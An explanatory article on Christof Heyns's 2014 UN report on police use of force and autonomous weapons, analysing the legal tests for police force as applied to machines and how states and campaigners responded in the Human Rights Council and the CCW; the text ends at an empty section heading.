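# Christof Heyns's 2014 UN report on police use of force and autonomous weapons

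## What the 2014 report says about autonomous weapons

In June 2014 Christof Heyns, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, presented a report to the United Nations Human Rights Council on the national laws that govern police use of force. The 23-page *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014, UN document A/HRC/26/36) is almost entirely about human police officers. Its last four paragraphs concern autonomous weapons systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Governments had recently agreed to discuss these weapons in a disarmament forum, and Heyns asked the Council to keep them on its own agenda too.

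### The mandate and the law behind it

Heyns wrote as the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, a post he had held since 2010, according to the University of Pretoria's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* (2014). Special Rapporteurs are unpaid independent experts. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, appoints each of them to study one subject, and their reports do not bind any state. Heyns's subject was unlawful killing by any weapon, in war and in peace. The Council's *Mandate of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, a June 2014 resolution, names the Geneva Conventions alongside human rights law as a framework of accountability for such killings.

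Those two bodies of law set very different limits on killing. Human rights law governs how states treat people at all times, and it allows a police officer to kill intentionally only to save another life. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, lets soldiers kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, provided the soldiers distinguish fighters from civilians and do not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. Whether a missile strike on a suspected militant is lawful can therefore depend on whether an armed conflict exists where the missile lands.

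Heyns's predecessor had asked in 2010 for an expert group to look into robotic weapons. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (A/HRC/23/47), studied them in full as "lethal autonomous robotics". He asked whether such machines could comply with humanitarian law, who would answer for the deaths they caused, and whether a machine should hold the power of life and death at all. He wanted the Council to call on every state to declare a national moratorium on at least making, testing, buying, transferring, deploying and using these weapons until states had agreed on an international framework, and he wanted a high-level panel of experts to report within a year. Only four of the study's 126 paragraphs deal with use outside armed conflict. In them he warned that governments could turn the weapons on domestic opponents and demonstrators,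 and that in police work the machines were bound to have difficulty meeting the stricter requirements of human rights law.

### A report about police officers

The 2014 report is mostly about police use of force. Its first 21 paragraphs list Heyns's visits, meetings and press releases, and paragraphs 22 to 132 make the case for reforming national laws on police use of force. Paragraphs 133 to 141 are mainly about armed drones, and paragraphs 142 to 145 about autonomous weapons. The cover of the English text is mistakenly labelled "Twenty-fifth session". According to the UN Human Rights Council's official record, Heyns presented the report at the 26th session, on 12 June 2014.

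Heyns cites an estimate that police may have caused as many as 21,000 of the world's 526,000 violent deaths in 2011, or one in 25. The figure includes both lawful and unlawful shootings. It comes from a study of armed violence that the Geneva Declaration Secretariat published in 2011, so the deaths probably occurred somewhat earlier. Heyns sets aside political murders and death squads, which nobody defends as lawful. He focuses on ordinary cases in which everyone accepts that police may use some force, but the statute either permits more force than international law does or provides no proper way to hold officers to account.

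To find out how common such statutes are, Heyns examined the legislation of 146 countries. In September 2013 he wrote to every UN member with a mission in Geneva to ask for its laws on the use of force. Twenty-five states sent their laws, many with detailed commentary, including Germany, Argentina, Iraq, Russia and Syria. For the other countries he relied on publicly available legislation. He then compared the laws with international standards, chiefly the rules that force must be necessary and proportionate to the threat, and that the state must investigate afterwards.

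Heyns found that in many states the legal requirement of necessity is worded loosely, with phrases such as "use all reasonable means necessary", which leaves the judgement to the officer and makes it hard for anyone to review later. Other laws limit the police to the least force the task requires but omit proportionality. Under such a law, an officer could shoot a fleeing thief if only a bullet would stop him, even if he endangers nobody.

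In other countries, the law permits lethal force based on the suspected crime rather than the danger a person poses. Some laws allow police to use it against anyone suspected of a felony, or of an offence that carries ten years or more in prison. Heyns objects that the length of a sentence is a poor guide to whether a person is dangerous. Some laws permit lethal force to protect property, and one allows officers to use lethal weapons to stop a demonstrator from passing a police barrier. Heyns traces some of this to colonial legislation. The British Riot Act of 1714 was a model for many former colonies, and France's overseas territories copied an 1848 law on public gatherings.

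The findings on accountability are as bad. Some statutes give officers immunity for using force, at times on condition that they acted in good faith. Where the force was used against an assembly, statutes often grant this immunity by removing the courts' jurisdiction altogether. Other statutes require prosecutors to get permission from a state body before charging an officer. While some countries were moving towards reform, Peru passed a law in January 2014 that exempted officers from criminal liability when they killed or injured someone in the course of their duties. But Heyns also quotes statutes that allow firearms only to preserve human life, and he treats separate rules for firearms as good practice.

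The survey supports the claim that bad laws exist in many places, but not much more. Heyns never counts how many of the 146 countries fail any of his criteria, and writes only of "some" states and "a large number". The UN press release that Unwanted Witness (2014) reposted uses "many". He quotes most provisions without naming the country, partly to save space and partly to avoid singling states out, although he put the laws he had collected on a public website. He also read only statutes, and a weak statute does not prove a weak system. In some legal systems the courts have supplied a proportionality test that the legislation lacks, and police operational orders may be stricter than either. Even a model statute may have no effect on what officers do. Heyns acknowledges all of these limits and describes good legislation as necessary but not sufficient for protecting life.

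### Drones first, then autonomous weapons

The weapons part of the report begins by distinguishing armed drones from autonomous weapons systems, which people often confuse. Neither has a person on board, but human operators on the ground decide whom a drone targets and when to release deadly force. An autonomous weapon, once activated, would select and engage its targets with no further human intervention. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Discusses Extrajudicial and Summary Executions and Internally Displaced Persons* (2014), the press summary of the 12 June meeting, confuses the two in its opening lines, where it gives armed drones as an example of autonomous weapons. It later reports Heyns drawing the distinction correctly.

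The 2014 report describes only the two ends of a continuum that Heyns had set out a year earlier. In the middle position on that continuum, a human supervisor watches the machine and can override it. Heyns doubted that this supervision would always be meaningful, because a robot may make decisions in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind them. He counted the weapon as autonomous in such cases.

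The 2014 report also states without qualification that autonomous weapons systems "have not yet been deployed". Whether that was true depends on how the definition is read. The 2013 report had listed several systems then in use, including the Phalanx, which automatically detects, tracks and engages missiles and aircraft approaching American warships, and Israel's Harpy, which finds and destroys radar emitters after launch. Heyns reconciled these examples with the claim of non-deployment in 2013 by limiting the claim to robots with "full lethal autonomy". Without that qualifier, a weapon like the Harpy is hard to exclude from a definition that requires only that the machine select and engage targets by itself.

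The report then discusses drones in more detail. Heyns dates the first reported drone strike outside a traditional armed conflict to 3 November 2002, in Yemen, and cites an estimate that drones had killed at least 2,835 people in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia up to February 2014. He writes that some of the strikes may have complied with humanitarian law. Others may have taken place where there was no armed conflict and human rights law applied, and he says these "almost certainly" did not meet its standards. He worries that leaving the rules open to rival interpretations will set a precedent for every state to claim wide discretion to kill, with little prospect of being held to account.

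In recommendation 141, Heyns asks the Council to express its views on how the law applies to armed drones and to set out the basic interpretations it considers applicable. He starts from four propositions that the European Union put to the General Assembly in October 2013, a position he calls minimalist. They are that existing international law is adequate to govern drone strikes, that the right to life depends on compliance with all the limits international law places on force, that states must not abandon central norms to suit current drone use, and that drone operations should be transparent. He adds a fifth, that any killing outside the narrow confines of armed conflict must meet the requirements of human rights law and be strictly necessary and proportionate.

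In paragraphs 142 and 143, Heyns describes how quickly other UN bodies had taken up autonomous weapons since his 2013 report. The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, and the UN's disarmament office had considered the subject, and the UN's disarmament research institute had started an expert process. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, had agreed to hold discussions on autonomous weapons in May 2014. Heyns welcomes their decision as "an important and serious step forward", but he does not propose a list of legal propositions on the subject himself.

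In paragraph 144, Heyns accepts that autonomous weapons are a disarmament issue and that states need to address them as one. He argues that they are also a human rights issue because they have far-reaching potential implications for the rights to life and human dignity. He sees a danger that states will use these weapons, as they have used drones, outside the geographical scope of established armed conflicts. He therefore wants the subject to stay on the Human Rights Council's agenda. If either the disarmament bodies or the human rights bodies dealt with it alone, he argues, they would lack the other's perspective and a lasting, comprehensive solution would be less likely.

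Heyns's argument here relies mainly on the drone analogy, which is reasonable. States acquired drones for war, and within a few years some were firing them in places where the existence of a war was disputed. If autonomous weapons followed the same path, a discussion focused on the battlefield would miss some of their uses. The appeal to dignity is harder to assess from the 2014 text, because Heyns does not defend it there and says that he will not repeat the detailed arguments of earlier reports. In 2013 he argued that a human being should take the decision to kill and bear the responsibility for it, even if a machine could satisfy humanitarian law and save lives on average. That objection would apply however accurate targeting became, so human rights bodies have a reason to stay involved even if engineers build machines that can tell fighters from civilians.

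Heyns had wanted both the human rights and disarmament communities in the discussion from the start. According to UN Geneva (2013), he told the Council in May 2013 that the debate needed to include disarmament voices. A year later the disarmament side had taken up the subject, and he saw a risk that the human rights side would leave it to them. He does not address the practical objection that two forums might produce rival standards, or that each might wait for the other to act.

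In recommendation 145, Heyns asks the Council to "remain seized" of autonomous weapons (UN language for keeping a matter under active consideration), particularly where the rights to life and dignity are concerned. He also asks it to engage with the work of the disarmament bodies and give its views as the debate develops. The request is modest compared with that of 2013. It includes no new study, panel or deadline, and it does not call on the Council to state the law, whereas recommendation 141 does so for drones. Paragraph 133 mentions an expert panel that the Council had already agreed to hold, in wording that could cover both drones and autonomous weapons. When the panel met, its subject was armed drones, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Holds Panel on Remotely Piloted Aircraft or Armed Drones* (2014).

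### Two common misdescriptions

The 2014 report, A/HRC/26/36, does not call for a moratorium on autonomous weapons, though campaign accounts have said it does. Its only recommendation on these weapons is paragraph 145. *Killer robots in the 26th Human Rights Council* (2014), published by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), states that Heyns used the paragraphs on autonomous weapons to reiterate his call for moratoria in armed conflict and in law enforcement. *UN rapporteurs call for ban* (2016), published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, attributes a moratorium call to UN reports of both 2013 and 2014.

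The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014), a synopsis from that May, correctly identifies only one recommendation in the new report and attributes the call for a moratorium to the earlier one. The statement that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) made to the Council on 13 June, which a member of Reaching Critical Will's own staff read out, does the same. Heyns may have repeated the call aloud that week, though the UN's summary of his presentation does not record it. Nothing in the 2014 report suggests that he had withdrawn it.

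The report covers police force in one part and autonomous weapons in another, and Heyns does not connect the two, so it is also a misdescription to say that the report analyses autonomous weapons in policing. He never asks whether a machine could meet the standards he applies to police statutes. His section on less-lethal weapons, such as tear gas and electric-shock devices, covers their medical risks, a largely self-regulated market and the need for independent guidelines, but does not mention autonomy. Even the warning in paragraph 144 about the use of autonomous weapons beyond armed conflict draws on drone strikes abroad and contains nothing like the 2013 passage about robots and demonstrators.

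Some of the confusion began during the Human Rights Council debate. According to UN Geneva's summary, Indonesia asked Heyns what he had meant by the need for "clear and appropriate international standards" on autonomous lethal weapons. In the report, that phrase appears in paragraph 105, which is about less-lethal weapons. Heyns went further when speaking than he had in the report. He told the Council that autonomous weapons had implications for human rights in law enforcement as well as in armed conflict. At a side event the day before, according to WILPF's *Discussing Killer Robots at the Human Right Council* (2014), he described a continuum from lethal autonomous weapons to less-lethal ones that police might use to deliver tear gas or electric shocks. Amnesty International (2014), in a written statement to the same session, supported a prohibition that would include less-lethal robotic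 weapons, in and out of armed conflict. Heyns wrote about autonomous systems in policing that August, in a separate report to the General Assembly, A/69/265.

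## The legal test for police force and its application to machines

A machine that uses force for the police must meet at least the standards that bind a human officer. Heyns set out those standards in paragraphs 55 to 85 of his June 2014 report, A/HRC/26/36, to judge the national laws he surveyed. He discussed machines in his August report, A/69/265, but did not reach a firm conclusion about them until a 2016 article.

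### What makes police force lawful

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty on civil liberties, prohibits states from "arbitrarily" depriving anyone of life. Heyns takes "arbitrary" to mean contrary to international standards. He draws the details of those standards from court judgments and two UN texts, the 1979 Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials and the 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms. Neither text is a treaty, but he treats both as authoritative statements of the law. The state must justify any death its officers cause, and a killing that fails even one of the requirements he lists is arbitrary.

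Police force must first have a legal basis, meaning a published domestic law that authorises it and complies with international standards. An officer who obeys a statute that falls short of those standards can still kill unlawfully. The force must also have a legitimate objective, and the only one for lethal force is to save a person's life or protect someone from serious injury.

Necessity covers whether to use force and how much. Heyns divides it into three parts, following the legal scholar Nils Melzer. Qualitative necessity means that the officer cannot achieve the objective without potentially lethal force. Quantitative necessity means using no more force than the objective requires. Temporal necessity means that the person presents an immediate threat, which Heyns measures in seconds rather than hours.

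Heyns compares necessity to a ladder of increasing force and proportionality to a scale that determines how far up the ladder an officer may go. Shooting a fleeing thief may be necessary to arrest him, but a life outweighs stolen property, so the officer must let him escape if he poses no immediate danger. Under what Heyns calls the "protect life" principle, a life may be taken intentionally only to save a life.

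The principle comes from the ninth of the Basic Principles, which sets two thresholds. Officers may use firearms against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and Heyns gives violent rape as an example of a serious enough threat. They may shoot to kill only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". He applies the same rule to other weapons designed to kill, including bombs and drone missiles.

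Precaution, which Heyns thinks lawyers often overlook, concerns what happens before a confrontation. Once an officer has a finger on the trigger, it may be too late to save anyone, so the state has to plan, train and equip its forces to avoid that moment. His example is *McCann and Others v the United Kingdom*, a 1995 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. Soldiers had shot a group of terrorists in the honest but mistaken belief that the terrorists were about to trigger an explosion. The Court held that the soldiers' use of lethal force did not violate the right to life, but that the poor control and organisation of the operation did. Andrea Spagnolo (2017), an international lawyer at the University of Turin, notes in *Human rights implications of autonomous weapon systems in domestic law enforcement* that the Court also criticised the soldiers' shoot-to-kill instructions. The case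 is relevant to machines because people make most of the decisions about an automated weapon before it encounters anyone.

Police must also not use more force against some groups than others because of race or ethnicity. After using force, they must get medical help to the injured and tell their relatives. The state must investigate suspicious deaths promptly and independently, with some public scrutiny. It must also be able to hold commanders responsible as well as the officers who fired. Heyns regards a failure to investigate as itself a violation of the right to life.

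### From less-lethal weapons to unmanned ones

Necessity and proportionality apply to batons and tear gas as well as guns. The Basic Principles require states to develop "non-lethal incapacitating weapons", which Heyns says reads almost like an unqualified endorsement, because people knew little about the risks in 1990. In paragraphs 101 to 107 of the June report, he accepts that such weapons can spare lives by giving police an alternative to firearms. But some kill, and those that can't be aimed at one person may hurt bystanders. He also reports the International Committee of the Red Cross's view that tear gas and similar riot-control agents should be the only toxic chemicals police use as weapons.

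That August, Heyns developed the point in *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014), his report to the General Assembly. He worried that officers would treat the label "less lethal" as permission and stop asking whether they were using the minimum force. He wanted specific standards, including limits on how much electricity a weapon may deliver or how much irritant a spray may release. Some standards would depend on the setting, such as bans on using tear gas grenades in closed spaces or tasers against people standing on walls. Independent experts might have to test each weapon in realistic conditions, such as darkness. More generally, he argued that technology that lets police control force more precisely gives them a greater responsibility for how they use it.

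He then turned to unmanned systems, his term for both remotely controlled and autonomous weapons. The South African company Desert Wolf was producing the Skunk, a crowd-control drone. Chaotic Moon Studios, an American firm, was developing a drone that fired an 80,000-volt dart. Another American company, Vanguard Defense Industries, had made one that could carry grenade launchers, a shotgun or a taser with a range of 100 feet. There were also armoured ground robots that could fire rubber bullets or mark supposed troublemakers with paint.

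This list shows that a market existed, but it is weak evidence that police already had autonomous weapons. Heyns does not say how far most of the products could work without an operator. He says Brazil and the United Arab Emirates used autonomous robots on crowds, but these only monitored people. The clearest case is an automatic tear-gas system that he attributes to a German company, VDI Technologiezentrum, but he cites no source for it. He cites news websites for several other entries and Prison Planet, a conspiracy site, for one. In a footnote to the same section he writes that autonomous weapons systems "are not yet in use", which is hard to reconcile with the tear-gas system if it worked as he describes.

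Heyns argues that the state has a duty to protect the people it polices, whereas in war it regards the other side as enemies. Soldiers may attack enemy fighters as a category, but a police officer has to consider the particular person, including what that person intends. Someone running towards a police line might be an attacker, or a parent looking for a child. Heyns adds that unmanned systems generally cannot capture anyone, so they remove the alternative to force that an officer on the spot would often have.

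He also objects on grounds of dignity, writing that using unmanned systems against striking mine workers "could easily be viewed as less than human treatment", even if the weapons were less lethal. The example would have had particular resonance in his own country, where police shot dead 34 striking miners at Marikana in August 2012, though he does not mention the shootings.

Heyns leaves open whether these weapons, and autonomous ones in particular, are lawful in themselves. If they are not, no police force may use them, however careful its rules; otherwise, lawyers must judge each use separately. Spagnolo points out that human rights law, unlike humanitarian law, contains no specific limits on weapons. Supporters of a prohibition would therefore have to rely on the general test and show that no realistic police use could satisfy it.

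Heyns also corrected his own vocabulary in the August report. His 2013 term and the CCW's term, "lethal autonomous weapons systems", both contained the word "lethal", which he now thought restricted the discussion unduly because it left out less-lethal uses such as policing.

His recommendations are more concrete than those he made in June. In paragraph 88 he asks the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene experts on less-lethal weapons and unmanned systems in policing and private security. They would examine whether the weapons were legal and what restrictions should apply, and the High Commissioner would then propose to the Human Rights Council a process for filling the gaps. In paragraph 89 he extends his June call for joint work by the disarmament and human rights bodies to expressly cover policing and less-lethal weapons.

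### A tear-gas barrier, step by step

Heyns gives one sentence to the German tear-gas system, which releases doses of gas if people ignore a warning and go further into a restricted area. He does not apply his own test to it, but the test is specific enough to apply. In the simplest version of such a system, a sensor would detect someone crossing a line, a loudspeaker would give a warning, and a valve would open if the person kept walking.

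The legal basis and the objective depend on people rather than on the machine. A legislature could authorise such a system and publish the rules, and keeping intruders out of a prison is a legitimate reason for some force. But the law would have to do more than permit gas against anyone who crosses a line. Heyns criticised the statute on demonstrators and police barriers for focusing only on order, and a law that went no further would have the same fault, though with a much milder weapon.

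The barrier first fails the test of qualitative necessity. Its sensor detects only that somebody moved forward after a warning. That person may be deaf, lost or running from an attacker. Some of the national laws Heyns collected require warnings in two or more languages, which would help foreigners but not deaf people. A guard could walk over, ask a question or make an arrest, but the barrier can only broadcast a warning and then release gas. It will therefore sometimes gas people who would have stopped if someone had spoken to them.

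The machine might satisfy quantitative necessity better than an officer. It can release a measured dose and shut off as soon as the person turns back, and it will not empty the canister in anger. The right dose depends on the wind and the person's health, but engineers can allow for some of that. Temporal necessity is harder to satisfy because the law requires an immediate threat, and the barrier, though it reacts within seconds, responds to a trespass. A trespass meets the legal requirement only where anyone past the line is already endangering someone.

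The operators could satisfy the duty of precaution by putting up fences and clear signs, keeping the gas out of enclosed spaces and having medical staff nearby. But all the requirements must be met, so careful preparation would not excuse gas that was unnecessary or disproportionate. Proportionality would be difficult to achieve because the barrier gives the same dose to a saboteur and to a child chasing a ball.

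A fixed line treats everyone alike, which could make it fairer than a prejudiced guard. It could lose that advantage if designers added software to rate intruders. Spagnolo warns about such profiling and cites the news organisation ProPublica's finding that risk-scoring software in American courts was biased against black people. The system could log every warning and dose, but investigators would still need a person to hold responsible. The law could specify that person in advance, perhaps the manager who chose the site and switched the barrier on.

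The machine fails the tests of necessity and proportionality because it can detect so little about the person in front of it. Better sensors would help, and so would a better site, such as the inner room of a vault, which nobody enters by mistake. But the people who chose that site have already done much of the judging. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) likewise argues that when a robot in war operates where there are no civilians, the human who sent it there has distinguished fighters from civilians.

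Now suppose a human operator watches through a camera and must press a button to release the gas. The operator can repeat the warning, wait, or send a guard, and so meet the requirements the automatic version failed. This works only if the operator has enough time and information to decide against releasing the gas. Spagnolo doubts that such systems would handle necessity and proportionality well, even with a human involved.

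A barrier armed with a firearm fails the test much earlier, because crossing a line does not by itself threaten anyone's life. Neither a machine nor an operator may shoot a person for it. An automatic gun would have to detect an imminent threat of death or serious injury and establish that nothing milder would stop it. The SGR-A1, a sentry gun on South Korea's border with the North, shows how far existing machines are from this. According to Spagnolo, it can issue warnings and recognise a dropped weapon or raised hands, and some commentators believe it can fire without a human decision, which its maker, Samsung, disputes. Recognising surrender is useful, but a person who does not surrender is not necessarily about to kill or seriously injure anyone.

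Spagnolo treats the SGR-A1 as an example of law enforcement, which is debatable for a gun on a military frontier. The classification matters because the law of war might permit a shot that police law forbids. The Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* cautions against assuming that the law of war governs such weapons, since it would often not be the primary legal framework.

### The 2016 conclusion

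In mid-2014 Heyns said he might have underestimated how quickly highly autonomous weapons would reach the police, according to the University of Pretoria. He hoped to set out elements of "meaningful human control" in his next report to the General Assembly. The part of A/69/265 on unmanned weapons does not use the phrase, but it is central to *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems* (Heyns, 2016), a *Human Rights Quarterly* article that grew out of his talk to the CCW meeting in May 2014.

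Here Heyns answers the question he had left open. Where humans keep meaningful control over the use of force, he argues, autonomous functions can make people better able to carry out their own decisions. For example, a camera could help an officer see that a suspect is holding a phone. He argues that the law should hold people to a higher standard when they have this added control. Where humans do not keep meaningful control, he calls the weapon fully autonomous and concludes that it should have no role in law enforcement, because police have a duty to protect the public and human rights law requires more personal judgement from them than the law of war requires from soldiers.

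If police force requires a human judgement about the case at hand, a weapon that operates without one cannot be lawful. It is harder to decide what counts as human control. The manager of the tear-gas barrier chose the line, the warning and the dose, which is a kind of control. In his 2017 article on war, Heyns accepts that people can exercise control from the "wider loop", for instance by choosing where to deploy a weapon. On that view, a well-sited barrier might count as being under human control. But in 2014 he had said that police must consider the circumstances of each case before using force, and nobody does that when the valve opens automatically. The 2014 standard seems better for policing, since it follows from the duty on which the argument is based.

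### Objections and replies

A robot does not need to defend its own life, so it can wait where a frightened officer may shoot someone who turns out to be harmless. Heyns concedes this advantage in war, writing that a ground robot could move closer to an unidentified person and shoot only if fired upon, which over many encounters might save a great number of lives. The argument looks even stronger in policing, where self-defence is one of the main grounds for using a gun.

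But much of this benefit comes from keeping the officer out of danger, which a remotely controlled robot also does. Autonomy adds something only when the radio link fails or a human would be too slow. If a gunman were about to kill a hostage and an autonomous machine could reliably stop him in time, the shot might satisfy the "protect life" principle, and under a ban the hostage would die. Heyns could not object here that machines are too limited, because the example assumes a machine without those limits. He would have to rely on accountability or dignity.

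Defenders of the technology can also say that machines would use less force and keep better records. Heyns's August report says that even force unlikely to kill must be the minimum the situation requires. Police might also use a weapon more often if it seemed harmless and put no officer at risk. Spagnolo quotes the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who expects robots to monitor conduct on the battlefield objectively and report violations. That would be valuable, but an unarmed camera can do much of it. Spagnolo regards constant recording of everyone as a threat to privacy. A log also may not show why the machine used force, and Spagnolo asks whether a victim's relatives would accept an account based on probabilities and algorithms. Common Dreams (2014) reported that when Heyns presented his report in October 2014, he too asked who would be responsible if things went wrong.

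The argument from dignity is more disputed. Heyns argues that a machine reduces its target to an object, and that the person facing it cannot appeal to anyone's humanity. This is his answer to the obvious objection that the victim dies whether a person or a computer fires. He compares autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty, under which legislators decide in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die and no judge can consider the individual. He acknowledges that the law on dignity is uneven. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights protects it explicitly, the European Convention on Human Rights does not list it as a right, and the International Covenant mentions it only in passing.

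The comparison with the death penalty is persuasive for killing, but much less so for tear gas. Heyns bases the striking-miners example on how people would perceive unmanned systems, so it applies to remotely controlled drones as much as to autonomous ones, and would count against machines that his 2016 article allows. Some miners might also prefer a robot with pepper spray to a line of nervous officers with rifles. Saxon's 2016 Leiden doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, offers a narrower version of the dignity argument. Saxon accepts that autonomous weapons may one day be able to meet the requirements of human rights law, but argues that using them regularly in police situations that call for complex value judgements would still violate dignity. This version doesn't depend on perception, but it still assumes that a correct decision can wrong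 someone because no human made it. The argument from individual judgement doesn't need that premise, and it was sufficient for the machines of 2014.

The scenario was also speculative. Spagnolo, who largely agrees with Heyns, called it "still a primitive one" in 2017, although he expected it to become real in the near future. His examples were mostly remotely controlled machines, patrol robots and border sentries. Nobody could then test how well an autonomous police weapon would judge necessity, so confident predictions that machines would never judge it well went beyond the evidence. Heyns had a reasonable answer to the complaint that it was too early to act. The General Assembly resolution governing the Human Rights Council explicitly requires it to help prevent violations, so the Council did not have to wait for the first one.

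## How states responded and why the issue went to a weapons treaty

By June 2014, when Heyns asked the Human Rights Council to keep autonomous weapons on its agenda, governments had already begun discussing them under the CCW. They had chosen that treaty as the forum less than six months after first debating the subject. Some governments thought the Council was the wrong place to discuss weapons at all, while others wanted both forums involved.

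### The first debate, May 2013

Heyns presented his study of "lethal autonomous robotics" to the Council on 30 May 2013. About twenty states responded, as did the European Union and the Organization of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), a group of mostly Muslim-majority states. *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (Wareham, 2013) reproduces their statements word for word from the UN's video recording. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a ban, but readers can check the Campaign's claims against the transcript.

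No state opposed further discussion. Pakistan wanted a ban and argued that drones had shown how hard it is to restrict a weapon once armies are using it. Sierra Leone and Cuba supported Heyns's moratorium. The United Kingdom said existing law was sufficient and that it would not support a ban.

Only France and Brazil proposed the CCW by name. France argued that the treaty would bring together the necessary legal, technical and military expertise, and it questioned the need for the expert panel that Heyns wanted the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene. Brazil supported the panel and suggested the CCW as a place to discuss future rules, "without prejudice to the need for this Council to assess the issue". The UK, the US and the EU wanted other forums to handle the subject. The EU specified arms control bodies within the UN, but none of the three named a particular forum. Switzerland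 supported the panel and did not name a forum either.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots blurred these differences in its later accounts. Its *Human rights concerns over killer robots* (2014) says that France, Switzerland, the UK and the US called for the CCW to take up the subject. Of these four, the transcript supports the claim only for France. The Campaign's *Consensus* (2013), written soon after the debate, correctly names Brazil and France, as does *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) by Article 36, a British group that helped found the Campaign.

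Several states also asked about uses outside war. Switzerland was worried about the rules on using force to maintain order, and Russia asked about "non-combat processes". Sierra Leone asked whether a robot killing an untried terrorism suspect outside a conflict zone would be an extrajudicial execution. That question clearly fell within Heyns's mandate, and a treaty on weapons of war was unlikely to answer it.

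### How the CCW took up the subject

France pursued its proposal that autumn. Sixteen states supported using the CCW when the General Assembly's disarmament committee met in October, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014). The French ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, was about to chair the treaty's annual meeting, and on 11 November he proposed three days of informal talks among experts. The parties extended the talks to four days and adopted the mandate on 15 November. They decide by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked the mandate.

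Gandenberger (2013), in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*, described the bargaining over the mandate's wording. Cuba wanted to delete the reference to "emerging technologies", but Israel and the US refused. China then suggested covering "existing" technologies too, without success. India secured a change that confined the talks to "the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention". Those purposes concern armed conflict, so the addition made it harder to argue that the talks covered police weapons. Austria and Brazil said the decision should not prevent other UN bodies, such as the Human Rights Council, from acting within their own mandates.

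More than 80 governments attended the meeting in Geneva on 13–16 May 2014. UN Geneva (2014) called the attendance a record and listed the topics as ethical, legal, military and technical. Human rights had no session of their own but came up repeatedly. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch raised them, and Reaching Critical Will lists seven participants that noted the relevance of human rights law: Brazil, Croatia, Egypt, the Holy See, Mexico, Sierra Leone and South Africa. Mexico gave the most direct reason, that the weapons might be used outside armed conflict. According to Boulanin and Grip's *Humanitarian arms control*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Ireland thought possible abuse in law enforcement deserved attention.

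Heyns spoke on 15 May in a personal capacity, not as Special Rapporteur. By Wareham's account, he urged the meeting not to ignore human rights law and said it was "equally important" for forums such as the Human Rights Council to address the weapons. He called meaningful human control a useful starting concept. He also wanted more women and more people from the Global South in the debate; all 18 expert presenters at the meeting were men. The US, by contrast, saw humanitarian law as the relevant framework because it governs the reviews that states carry out on new weapons.

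The talks' official subject was "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and participants disagreed about the word "lethal". Boulanin and Grip report that France found it useful for separating human from non-human targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) replied that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and how vulnerable the victim is, and that "non-lethal" weapons had killed people. If the ICRC was right, a mandate limited to lethal systems had no clear boundary. Heyns objected to the word that August because a narrow reading would leave out less-lethal police robots.

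### What states said in June 2014

Four weeks later, Heyns returned to the Council with the report on police use of force. WILPF counted 32 speakers in the dialogue of 12–13 June, nine of whom mentioned autonomous weapons. UN Geneva's summary covers only the first day, when 28 delegations spoke, and differs from WILPF's account on who raised the subject.

| Speaker | WILPF's account | UN Geneva's summary of 12 June |
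|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Council should stay involved | Supported Council work on armed drones; nothing on autonomous weapons |
| Pakistan | Council should stay involved | Council should stay involved |
| OIC | Council should stay involved | Nothing on autonomous weapons |
| Cuba | Welcomed Heyns's attention to the subject | Shared concerns about drones and autonomous lethal robots |
| Australia | Preferred disarmament forums | Not among the day's speakers |
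| United Kingdom | Preferred disarmament forums | Council not the place to discuss any weapon system |
| United States | Preferred disarmament forums | Supported further discussion; no forum given |
| China | Interested; no position on forum | Nothing on autonomous weapons |
| Russia | Interested; no position on forum | Asked about drone casualties; nothing on autonomous weapons |
| Indonesia | Not listed | Asked how states could formulate standards |

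The UN summary gives most speakers only a few sentences, and UN Geneva labels it as not an official record. It is decent evidence of the subjects a state raised, but it could easily have left others out. WILPF was listening for this subject in particular, so it probably caught remarks that the UN's writers dropped. Its omission of Indonesia may be a mistake, or WILPF may have decided that Indonesia's question was about less-lethal weapons, since the phrase Indonesia quoted came from that part of the report.

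Neither source gives the exact words used in 2014, which matter most for the United States. Without them, it is unclear whether the US repeated its 2013 view that the implications of these weapons went "beyond the Human Rights Council's core expertise" or only praised the CCW. Written statements would not be a fully reliable substitute, since Wareham found that in 2013 Cuba had endorsed the moratorium aloud although its written text never mentioned it.

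According to WILPF, three speakers supported Heyns's recommendation and three preferred to leave the issue to disarmament bodies. But Pakistan spoke both for itself and for the OIC, so the three supporters were two delegations, one of which also represented a large bloc. Nobody voted, and most governments expressed no view, so the count is weak evidence of what the Council as a whole wanted.

Most speakers focused on subjects other than autonomous weapons. The Council had combined Heyns's session with that of Chaloka Beyani, its expert on people displaced within their own countries, and the number of people displaced this way had reached a record 33.3 million. Many delegations spoke about displacement, and others responded to Heyns on policing. Argentina described its ban on firearms at demonstrations, the US described its use of police body cameras, and India said the exact international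 standards were unclear. In the UN summary, only Heyns connects autonomous weapons with law enforcement.

### How campaigners reacted

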